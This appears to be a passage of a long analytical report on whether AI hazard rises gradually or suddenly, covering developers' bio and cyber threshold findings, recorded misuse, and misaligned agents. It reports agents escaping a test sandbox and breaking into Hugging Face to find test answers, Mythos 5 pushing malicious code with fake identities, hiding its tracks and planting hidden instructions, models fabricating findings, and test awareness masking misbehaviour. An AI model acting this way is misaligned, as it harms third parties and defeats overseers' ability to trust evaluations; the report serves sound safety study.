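In April 2026, Anthropic found it "hard to be confident" whether Claude Mythos Preview had passed CB-1. The median expert grade was 2 out of 4, which Anthropic had said would be a meaningful sign of CB-1 capability. In the protocol trial, however, biologists using the model made more than twice the maximum number of fatal errors for a notable result. Anthropic left the question unresolved and applied filters at least as strong as those of ASL-3. Under the new policy, it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold if the matching safeguards are already in place.

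Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by the August Risk Report, which covers the period to 15 July, Anthropic was acting as though its most capable models had crossed CB-1 but not CB-2. In September, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1's status in three different ways in one system card. The summary states that the model has CB-1 capabilities. The main text says that this is difficult to establish with full confidence and that the company "conservatively" treats the model as having these capabilities. The section on test results concludes that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold.

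Dating the crossing by Anthropic's safeguards therefore gives May 2025, while dating it by the plainest statement in a summary gives September 2026. Using the later date would move a jump in the hazard curve from Opus 4 to a model several generations later.

Anthropic's rating of the remaining risk from known weapons also rose, from "very low but not negligible" in April to "low, but still not negligible" in September. Remaining risk depends on safeguards as well as on the models, so the rating does not measure hazard alone. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company disclosed in August that its biological filters had not been running on contractors' conversations for eleven months. The rating could have risen because the models improved, because confidence in the safeguards fell, or both.

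### Novel weapons and the experts' ratings

Anthropic intended the CB-2 threshold to mark a more distinct change. Under its April 2026 definition, a model would cross the threshold if it significantly helped a threat actor, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, produce weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The company acknowledged that many models already met this definition if it was read literally, because they make such teams more productive in general. It meant "a major step-change", like the one a team would get from continuous access to a world-leading expert.

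By September, Anthropic had rewritten the definition to match. A model now crosses CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few specialists whose scarcity is the main barrier to developing novel weapons. The new wording is clearer, but "not crossed" in September means something somewhat different from what it meant in April.

The judgment rests heavily on expert ratings. Specialists in biology and chemistry develop a catastrophic scenario with the model's help, then rate that help:

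| Rating | The model's help |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search |
| 1 | Comparable to a junior specialist with one or two years' experience |
| 2 | Saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields |
| 3 | Comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist |
| 4 | Rare, crucial insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert |

In April, Anthropic set a rule that it would consider a model's CB-2 capability plausible if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, gave the model a 4. None of them gave Mythos Preview a 4. In September, the biologists' median score for Mythos 5.1 was again 2, and those who had also tested its predecessor, Mythos 5, rated the new model the same or lower. Two of the three chemists considered it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while the third found it a very weak assistant and gave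 it a 0.

Such a rule can make gradual progress look sudden. On a hypothetical panel of 15 experts, at least five would have to give a 4. If each expert independently has a 20% chance of giving a 4, the panel meets the rule 16% of the time. If that chance rises to 40%, the panel meets it 78% of the time. Doubling each expert's chance of giving a 4 would therefore probably change the official finding, even if the model's abilities had improved only gradually.

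Anthropic also ran an exercise that came closer to testing whether a model can replace a specialist. Five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. The two teams with plant-disease specialists scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

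On this task, the model seems to have made up for most of the difference in expertise. Anthropic agrees, but notes that specialists kept a modest advantage because they spotted technical problems the model missed. In one case, several resistance genes acted on connected pathways, which created a trade-off the model did not mention. Five teams are too few to measure the size of that advantage, and results from a defensive task in plant biology may not apply to weapons work.

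The case against a CB-2 finding is based on weaknesses the experts observed in Mythos 5.1. The model rarely produced new ideas and tended to produce the same design whatever the prompt. It accepted the user's framing too readily, reassured users about real obstacles until they challenged it, and sometimes misreported the conclusions of papers it cited. Some of its yield and dose figures were guesses, and some of its errors of scale were as large as tenfold. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught more of these mistakes.

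Anthropic also had its in-house STEM Fellows use Mythos 5.1 to try to design a new or enhanced agent capable of mass harm. The model contributed substantially, helping to choose a target and refine an approach, but significant gaps in laboratory protocols and operational planning made the plans only marginally feasible. The fellows found that the model pushed back on weak ideas, but they needed their own expertise to ask questions that drew out useful information.

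Automated tests were less reassuring. In one, models had to predict which modified shells of a harmless virus would assemble correctly. Anthropic had set the performance of a basic application of a specialised protein model as its threshold for notable capability, and Mythos 5.1 exceeded it using only its own knowledge. Anthropic considers success on this test necessary but far from sufficient for designing novel agents.

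Outside researchers who reviewed the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but they found the assessment thin. It depended on the subjective judgments of a few people, including only three chemists. On the RNA design task, human specialists had two or three hours, while the model had a budget of a million tokens, worth about $50. The reviewers thought a larger token budget might have revealed more ability. They were most concerned that Anthropic had reported no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk, although METR had tested the model for other dangers.

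The LessWrong essay objects that findings about CB-2 will lean towards "not crossed" even if everyone involved is honest. A company needs evidence that a model can help with nearly the whole process of developing a weapon before it can find that the model has crossed the threshold, so one missing piece is enough for a finding of "not crossed". Since nobody can test the whole process, there will almost always be a missing piece. The essay proposes intermediate warning levels tied to things a company can measure, such as how long a task takes or how much human correction the model needs.

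Anthropic has already moved some way in this direction without setting formal levels. It restricted access to advanced biology more tightly on Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 than on weaker models, even though it found that neither had crossed CB-2. The tendency to judge that a threshold has not been crossed therefore reduces protection less than it otherwise might, but outsiders have no rule for predicting the next restriction.

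### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's policy has two capability levels for biology. A model reaches "High" if it could give novices meaningful help with known threats, and "Critical" if it could help experts create new ones. *AI and biological risk*, a forecasting post on the Alignment Forum, treats these levels as roughly equivalent to Anthropic's two thresholds for weapons.

OpenAI first treated a model as having High capability in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks. It did so as a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, it did the same in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. A model has High capability in cybersecurity if it removes an existing bottleneck to attacks, for example by automating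 whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached this level, but could not rule it out.

Google DeepMind sets alert levels on its tests so that a model should trigger them before it reaches a danger threshold, which the company calls a critical capability level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the alert for cyberattacks, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, released that August, triggered the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google did not conclude that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the critical level, but thought a revised version might do so within months.

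| Date | Model | Field | Developer's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Known weapons | Could not rule the threshold out |
| Mid-2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cyber | Early warning, threshold not reached |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Biology | High, as a precaution |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Known weapons | Early warning |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Cyber | High, as a precaution |

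None of these findings was based on a demonstration that a model could do what the threshold describes. In biology, the three companies reached their findings within about three months of one another. Steady improvement at similar rates could explain this timing, because the companies' models were similarly capable, their thresholds were similar, and they used some of the same tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test. The timing therefore does not establish that hazard rose suddenly in the summer of 2025.

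Google's cyber threshold was explicitly a point on a gradual scale. A model would reach it by cutting the cost or resources needed for high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. A model that cut costs by a factor of nine would be almost as dangerous but would not reach the threshold.

### Restricted releases

Anthropic's strictest decision about access was not based on any danger threshold. In April 2026, the company gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that maintain important software, and only for defensive work. The model could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help, and Anthropic wanted defenders to have this ability first. The company states that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction, and the four risks in its February report do not include cyberattacks by outsiders.

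The decision is in some ways better evidence of a sudden change than the ASL-3 decision, because no rule or earlier commitment forced it. Anthropic was responding to what it called a "striking leap" in cyber capability over Opus 4.6. The UK AI Security Institute's results from the same month also put the model far above the earlier trend. But holding a model back to give defenders time would also make sense after a long, gradual rise in capability, once models could find the remaining flaws in common software.

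In the next generation, Anthropic released one model as Fable 5 for the general public and as Mythos 5, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. The two September models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, have identical parameters, so they have the same hazard in this report's sense and differ only in residual risk. Having two versions lets Anthropic loosen or tighten access by field. For example, Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code but blocks other cyber work that Mythos 5.1 allows.

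In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic says it also deliberately blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5 to the public, because skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. The block was therefore a response to both the model's ability and uncertainty about who was asking.

Governments can also restrict a release, and their decisions are just as hard to interpret as measurements of a model's hazard. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, the US Commerce Department, worried that users could get around Fable's safeguards, reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off foreign nationals' access. Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide, and the department later lifted its restrictions, although the model's hazard was the same throughout.

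### Whether a crossed threshold means a jump in hazard

A model can cross a danger threshold even when hazard is rising steadily. Suppose that hazard grows by 10% with each new model and that the threshold is 100. If one model is at 95, the next is at 104.5. The developer then adopts much stronger safeguards and news reports announce that the threshold was crossed, although hazard grew by the same 10% as it did the time before.

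Anthropic's long doubt about CB-1 is consistent with this. If Opus 4 had been several times as dangerous as Sonnet 3.7, evidence of the difference should have accumulated quickly, but Anthropic was still qualifying its answer sixteen months and several model generations later. SecureBio likewise expects dangerous biological capability to emerge along a spectrum of uplift rather than at a single threshold, because a user must still obtain materials and do physical work. It thinks cyber thresholds are better defined, since a model can act directly on computer systems.

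But doubt can also come from poor measurement. The plausible range for Opus 4's uplift ran from about 1.4 to 4.4, a factor of three. If uplift kept rising by two thirds per generation, as it did between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, the bottom of that range would reach a fixed threshold more than two generations after the top did. A large jump in uplift would have shortened this period of doubt, but only if the trial could measure it. The written-plan trial could not record uplift above 4, and Anthropic did not run it on the stronger models that followed. The sixteen months of doubt are therefore only weak evidence that hazard rose gradually.

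There are also good reasons to expect hazard to rise abruptly in some cases. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, identifies three technical barriers that make it very unlikely that one person or a very small group could engineer a virus and start an epidemic. It ties its proposed capability thresholds to the erosion of those barriers. Such thresholds are not arbitrary, because a model that scores only slightly higher on tests could be the first to help an attacker overcome a barrier.

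CB-2 has a similar rationale. Suppose twenty groups have the money, laboratories and intent to develop a novel weapon, but only one can recruit the specialist it needs. A model that only saves experts time helps that one group, while a model that can replace the specialist makes all twenty dangerous. If AI went from useless to reliable in that role within one model generation, hazard would rise twentyfold, even though the new model might score only slightly higher on most tests.

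The size of the jump depends on how abruptly the model becomes reliable. If the model can successfully replace the specialist 5% of the time, the nineteen other groups add nearly as much expected harm as the first group poses alone, so the hazard almost doubles. At 50%, the hazard is more than ten times its original level. A developer that waits for proof that a model can fully replace a specialist might not declare CB-2 crossed until after most of this rise. The threshold would still reflect a real barrier, but the date of the crossing would not show when that barrier began to weaken.

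The official finding is therefore less informative than whether the model's remaining weaknesses prevent the work or only make it harder. If a team needs original ideas and has no other source of them, hazard may stay low until models can supply them, and then rise quickly. If a competent biologist can compensate for the model's poor judgment, hazard is already rising as the model gets faster and more knowledgeable. The crop exercise supports the second possibility for trained teams, since generalists came close to specialists despite the model's flaws. The gaps in the STEM Fellows' plans give some support to the first, at least for novel weapons.

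Repeating the same exercises on successive models, with the same graders and with both specialists and generalists in every round, would help to distinguish a gradual rise in hazard from a sudden one caused by a barrier giving way. In a gradual rise, the gap between specialists and generalists would narrow steadily and feasibility scores would increase slowly. If a barrier gave way, the scores would stay near the bottom of the scale for several rounds, then rise sharply within one.

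## Misuse recorded in deployed systems

Records of misuse show what some people have done with models and the damage that resulted, while threshold decisions are judgments about what people might do. If harm closely tracks capability, later cases involving stronger models should be worse than earlier ones.

### Cyberattacks with Claude

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, collected passwords, decided which data to take and analysed victims' finances to set the ransoms. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000, but some were higher. The criminal directed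 the operation throughout and gave Claude a file containing preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work against about 30 organisations. It mapped networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

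Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions, though the victims included major technology companies and government agencies. The attackers had to check Claude's results because it often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The attackers in its cyber cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but the company does not say which version each group used. It did not name the versions in the two 2025 cases either, so nobody outside the company can relate the harm in these cases to the capability of the model involved.

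| Attacker | What Claude did | What people did | Targets and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian spies | Rebuilt malware when security products detected it, ran phishing, extracted data | Made each targeting decision, refined the workflows | More than 20 organisations targeted; over 300,000 identity records stolen from one government authority |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Explored victims' systems, wrote and ran scripts to extract data | Set general goals, demanded ransoms | Data stolen from about 200 customers of one software company and thousands of customers of another |
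| Chinese-speaking group, including two students | Searched for flaws in security products around the clock | Reviewed the output, carried out intrusions by hand | About 50 organisations targeted; student and citizen records stolen |
| Russian-speaking extortionist | Probed and attacked web applications without supervision | Chose the targets, sought payment | 26 gigabytes stolen from one victim, $1.5–2.5 million sought; about 30 AI companies attacked in four days |
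| French-speaking activist | Helped write an exploit, managed other agents, built a search engine for stolen personal data | Chose political targets, published the data | 42 targets, at least 14 breached; about 140,000 records stolen from one platform, including political opinions |

In these investigations, uplift means how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it. Anthropic considers its speed, scale and depth. For speed, one attacker went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. For scale, another took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. Depth is harder to define, but the Russian group's work on a stolen drone vision system is probably an example. The group spent several days reverse-engineering the system and recovered its design, parts list and details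 of an unannounced product. Anthropic gives no ratios and has no control group to show how far the same attackers would have got without Claude.

### Whether the harm grew

The closest comparison is between the two people who worked alone. The criminal may have hit 17 organisations in a month in 2025, and the activist got into at least 14 during a month-long campaign in spring 2026. The number of victims per attacker did not grow over the roughly nine months between them, although the UK AI Security Institute's faster trend implies that the length of hacking task a frontier model could complete grew nearly fourfold.

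Comparing the largest cases, however, shows a large increase in the number of victims. Thousands of organisations lost data in one of the 2026 thefts, over a hundred times as many as in the 2025 extortion campaign. But the attacker, ShinyHunters, reached all of them through a single software supplier and was already known for large data thefts. The records are therefore compatible with anything from no growth to a hundredfold increase, depending on which cases one compares.

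More automated attacks were not reliably more harmful. Anthropic concludes that "autonomy and harm are separate axes", because a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises. Autonomy makes each attack cheaper, which makes less valuable targets worth attacking and favours many small attacks.

Influence operations show a similar gap between output and effect. A French advertising agency used Claude to run about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages but attracted little visible interest from real readers. The operations that reached the most real people used state broadcasters that already had an audience, which better writing by a model does not provide.

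This misuse falls far short of a catastrophe, even by the regulatory threshold of $1 billion in damage. If all 17 organisations in the 2025 campaign had paid $500,000 each, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1% of the threshold. Disruption and repairs would add to the damage, but probably not enough to reach $1 billion.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was running models on the exploit-writing test ExploitGym with their cyber safeguards reduced. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that month that the models had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers. Nobody had asked them to do this, and they are the most capable models known to have broken into another company.

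Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarises a review by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents, each running in its own sandbox, used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model of comparable scale.

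According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the internet on 8 July through a previously unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages. Two days later, one of them found 14 Hugging Face login credentials in a public dataset. On 11 July, agents uploaded malicious datasets that made Hugging Face's servers disclose secrets and then run the agents' commands. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. They ran code on 41 servers in all and downloaded four private code repositories.

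People had set up the test and missed several warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity from an earlier run, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. An alert finally exposed the activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

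The recorded harm was small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. According to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, the only customer-facing data compromised was in five datasets that held solutions to hacking tests. Hugging Face also had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and reconstruct more than 17,000 actions.

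This incident is better evidence about hazard than Anthropic's cases because the usual safeguards were off. It also confirms that skill on simulated networks can carry over to a real company with defenders. Yet these models did less harm than the weaker ones the ShinyHunters affiliates used, because the agents were looking for test answers rather than money. Capability limited what the agents could reach, but an extortionist with the same access could have done far more damage.

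Security specialists disagree somewhat about how new the attack was. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new, but not its techniques, and recommends familiar defences such as short-lived credentials. This argument fits the agents' use of stolen credentials better than it fits their finding and combining several previously unknown flaws. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and expects many other models, including open-source ones, to have comparable abilities soon.

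### Five biology cases

The biology cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report involve working scientists, and the company does not claim that any of them meant harm. It withholds their names, institutions and countries.

- In May 2026, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application to enhance a mosquito-borne virus. The work was to take place at a military research institute. The request came through a platform that hid its users' location, and its developer later made it send requests that Claude would refuse to more permissive models.
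- A researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters blocked this work on stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and then Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judges that they gave limited, mostly clerical help.
- Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The filters allowed it, partly because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.
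- A state-supported researcher built a catalogue of venom toxins and a system for optimising them. The stated aim was new medicines, but some of the toxins cause paralysis.
- Another researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme and told Claude to keep their descriptions vague in progress reports.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

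The company states that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were "well below the threshold" at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It can no longer give that assurance for its current models. This is compatible with its decision to put Opus 4 under ASL-3, which concerned help for people with only basic training. The company bases its statement on tests, but the recorded cases are at least consistent with it. In the bird flu case, the two older models helped with routine tasks, while Opus 5 designed a study. This is weak evidence of a trend because it is a single comparison in which the tasks and filters differed.

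Outside experts were cautious about what the cases mean. In *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, says that nobody can determine from these accounts whether the research was linked to a weapons programme. All the pathogens are existing public health threats, and armed forces also fund research to protect their own troops. Users who hid their location could have been concealing weapons work, but they could equally have been scientists trying to reach the best available tools. Another expert, speaking anonymously, considers the cases consistent with legitimate researchers getting around regional blocks.

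Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching and publishing the attempts, but pointed out that it did both voluntarily. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, is uneasy that companies must make such judgments for society without democratic oversight, according to *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have*, an Associated Press story published by WDBO.

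None of the five cases involves a novice or anyone who declared a wish to cause harm, so they provide almost no evidence about the danger that Anthropic's threshold for known weapons addresses.

### What distorts the count

The number of published cases depends on how many people try to misuse a model, how many of them the company detects, and how many of those cases it chooses to publish. If a company's users tripled in a year and its detection rate rose from 20% to 40%, it would record six times as many cases, even if the average user were no more dangerous. The actual harm would triple, but only because there were more users.

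Anthropic also selects which cases to publish, and describes them as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse. It chose to publish five biology cases, so comparing that number with next year's would reveal little about changes in misuse.

Nearly all the cases in the September 2026 report involved models weaker than Anthropic's best. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models, apart from one case of *distillation*, in which another developer trains its own model on Claude's answers. The weaker models may have been good enough, since most of the cyberattacks relied on familiar methods such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. But access limits and filters also kept attackers away from the stronger models. The bird flu researcher ended up on weak models because the filters on better ones blocked the work. The Russian-speaking extortionist tried more than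 a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, and all failed. The lack of recorded misuse is therefore evidence about the residual risk of Fable and Mythos with these safeguards in place, not about the hazard they would pose without them.

Some misuse also escapes notice. Attackers who use stolen access keys hide among the legitimate owner's traffic. Anthropic has agreed to keep no record of some customers' conversations, and the platform in the first biology case used such a service. A developer usually can no longer see an operation once it moves to another company's model. The victim may know even less than the developer. When Hugging Face announced its break-in, it could not tell which model had carried out the attack, or whether that model was hosted or available for anyone to download.

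Legal reporting duties would not necessarily fix this. Two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the act would require developers to report only a short list of events, such as 10 or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control, and only when they happen outside structured testing. The Hugging Face intrusion began in a structured test, so the official count might never include it.

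### Why no catastrophe has happened yet

The simplest explanation for the absence of a catastrophe is that the hazard is still low. The other possibility is that the hazard is already substantial, but attempts are rare and no capable attacker has made one yet.

In biology, the absence of a successful attack so far is weak evidence about whether the hazard from models is low or high. Suppose that someone seriously attempts to start a pandemic once every ten years, on average, and that a successful attempt would kill a million people. If models give such an attempt a 1% chance of success, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, compared with 20,000 if the chance is 20%. Yet a decade would pass without a successful attempt 99% of the time in the first case and 82% of the time in the second. Someone who initially thought the two cases equally likely would, after ten years without a successful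 attempt, still put the probability of the 20% case at about 45%.

The record of cyber misuse is more informative than the biological record because attempts are common. In the published cases, attackers used Claude against well over a hundred organisations, and the known results were theft, extortion and exposure of private data. This suggests that 2025 models, with their safeguards, pose little risk of catastrophe when used by thieves and spies. If that changed, investigators would probably see growing losses from smaller attacks first, whereas there might be no such warning in biology.

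Thieves and spies rarely want to destroy the systems they break into. One group of extortionists claimed it could control the charging current of car chargers in customers' homes. Attackers with that kind of access who wanted to cause physical damage would be much more dangerous, but the published cases include no such group.

The strongest models have also had little time to cause harm. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only in September 2026. Even if a model caused one catastrophe a year on average, there would be a 78% chance of no catastrophe in its first three months.

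## Misaligned behaviour and automated AI research

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. When a model can cause harm without a malicious user, its hazard depends on both what it can do and what it tends to do. The expected harm in a year is roughly the number of tasks people give the model, times the probability that it acts harmfully in a task, times the average damage when it does.

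The damage a model could do and how often it acts harmfully can move in opposite directions. Suppose a new model could do five times as much damage as its predecessor. Its hazard is half as high if it acts harmfully a tenth as often, but two and a half times as high if it acts harmfully half as often. A model can therefore behave better and still be more hazardous, which is how Anthropic could describe Claude Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* discusses this pair of descriptions.

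For misaligned behaviour, hazard is the harm to expect from the model as trained, before anyone adds monitoring, isolation or human review. This includes the effect of the model's own tendencies. Developers can't remove these the way they remove refusals to test what a model would do for a criminal, because training produces the tendencies along with the model's capabilities.

### The attack on a real software project

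AISI's *Incident Report* covers a hacking challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models in July 2026. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also tried to plant hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

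Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (3%). A gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the runs were independent, but they were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts, so unsanctioned actions in one run may have led to more in others.

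The test conditions also encouraged this behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the rules, and AISI had not told the models to avoid deceiving people. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 acted the same way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

Such behaviour has been far rarer under other conditions. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet and found three incidents of unauthorised access to real systems, or about one in 47,000. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, which the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts of many kinds found nothing else as serious. In all four incidents, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without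 internet access.

Tests of other kinds of misbehaviour have also been more reassuring. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues gave four frontier models the role of coding assistant inside an AI company and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. A model's tendency to cause harm therefore varies with the task, the instructions and what the model can access, so a rate from one test can't be assumed to hold in ordinary use.

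### The replay with newer models

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether the attack was a one-off. They ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone unconnected to the task. Each model's written reasoning included its main reasons for stopping short.

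| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver an attack | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |
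| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

Anthropic's rate rose steeply from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, then fell 200-fold by Mythos 5.1. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, since most of its runs hit a length limit before finishing. OpenAI's rate rose with each model. If the fall at Anthropic is real, this part of the hazard went down, because the fall is larger than any plausible gain in capability over the same few months. This does not happen with misuse, where a more capable model without safeguards is at least as useful to an attacker as a weaker one.

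Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that attack rates rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra partly because the models became more capable. When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, the usual reason was an obstacle such as being unable to register an account. A harmful tendency can stay hidden until a model has the skill to act on it. For example, if a model is willing to attack in 60% of runs but gets past the obstacles only 10% of the time, testers would record an attack rate of 6%. If its successor is just as willing but gets past them 90% of the time, they would record 54%.

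In a second experiment, the researchers resumed the original incident just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include as many as 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every sample. When asked separately, it usually acknowledged that the attack would harm a real person. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

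The other models also looked worse here than in the simulated challenges. Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5, which had delivered almost no attacks of their own, often continued this one, and only Opus 5.5 never did. A model that rarely starts an attack may still continue one already in its record of the task, and long tasks routinely depend on such records.

Mythos 5 often justified the attack by concluding that the maintainer was simulated. It cited as evidence a settings file for AI coding tools, which many human programmers also have, and sometimes the fact that the year was 2026. All the invalid arguments the researchers catalogued favoured continuing. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to confirm this.

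### Why awareness of testing blurs the result

The newer Claude models attacked less, but their output also mentioned more often that they might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5's output mentioned this in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test might behave differently when nothing suggests one. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of testing explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues do not confidently attribute it to either.

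Test awareness could explain the whole fall in the attack rate only if Mythos 5.1 recognised almost every test. If it were as willing to attack as Mythos 5 but held back whenever it recognised a test, it would have to recognise 99.5% of tests to lower the rate from 60% to 0.3%. If it recognised and held back in 80% of tests, an overall rate of 0.3% would mean it attacked in 1.5% of the others, still far less often than Mythos 5.

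However, it is hard to rule out that Mythos 5 recognised the test in nearly every run, because a model's written reasoning may not mention everything it could work out. Mythos 5 raised the idea of an alignment test unprompted in 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified one.

A model's belief that its target is fake can also raise the measured attack rate. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its attack rate might be below 32% against targets it believed were real. But that belief does little to protect real people, since Mythos 5 stated the same belief while attacking a real maintainer.

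As models get better at recognising tests, their measured tendency to misbehave could fall even if their true tendency stays the same. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that training may simply teach models to do well on companies' alignment tests. AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models are also becoming harder to monitor.

### From "very low" to "low"

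In October 2025, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as "very low but not negligible", according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In August 2026, the company raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

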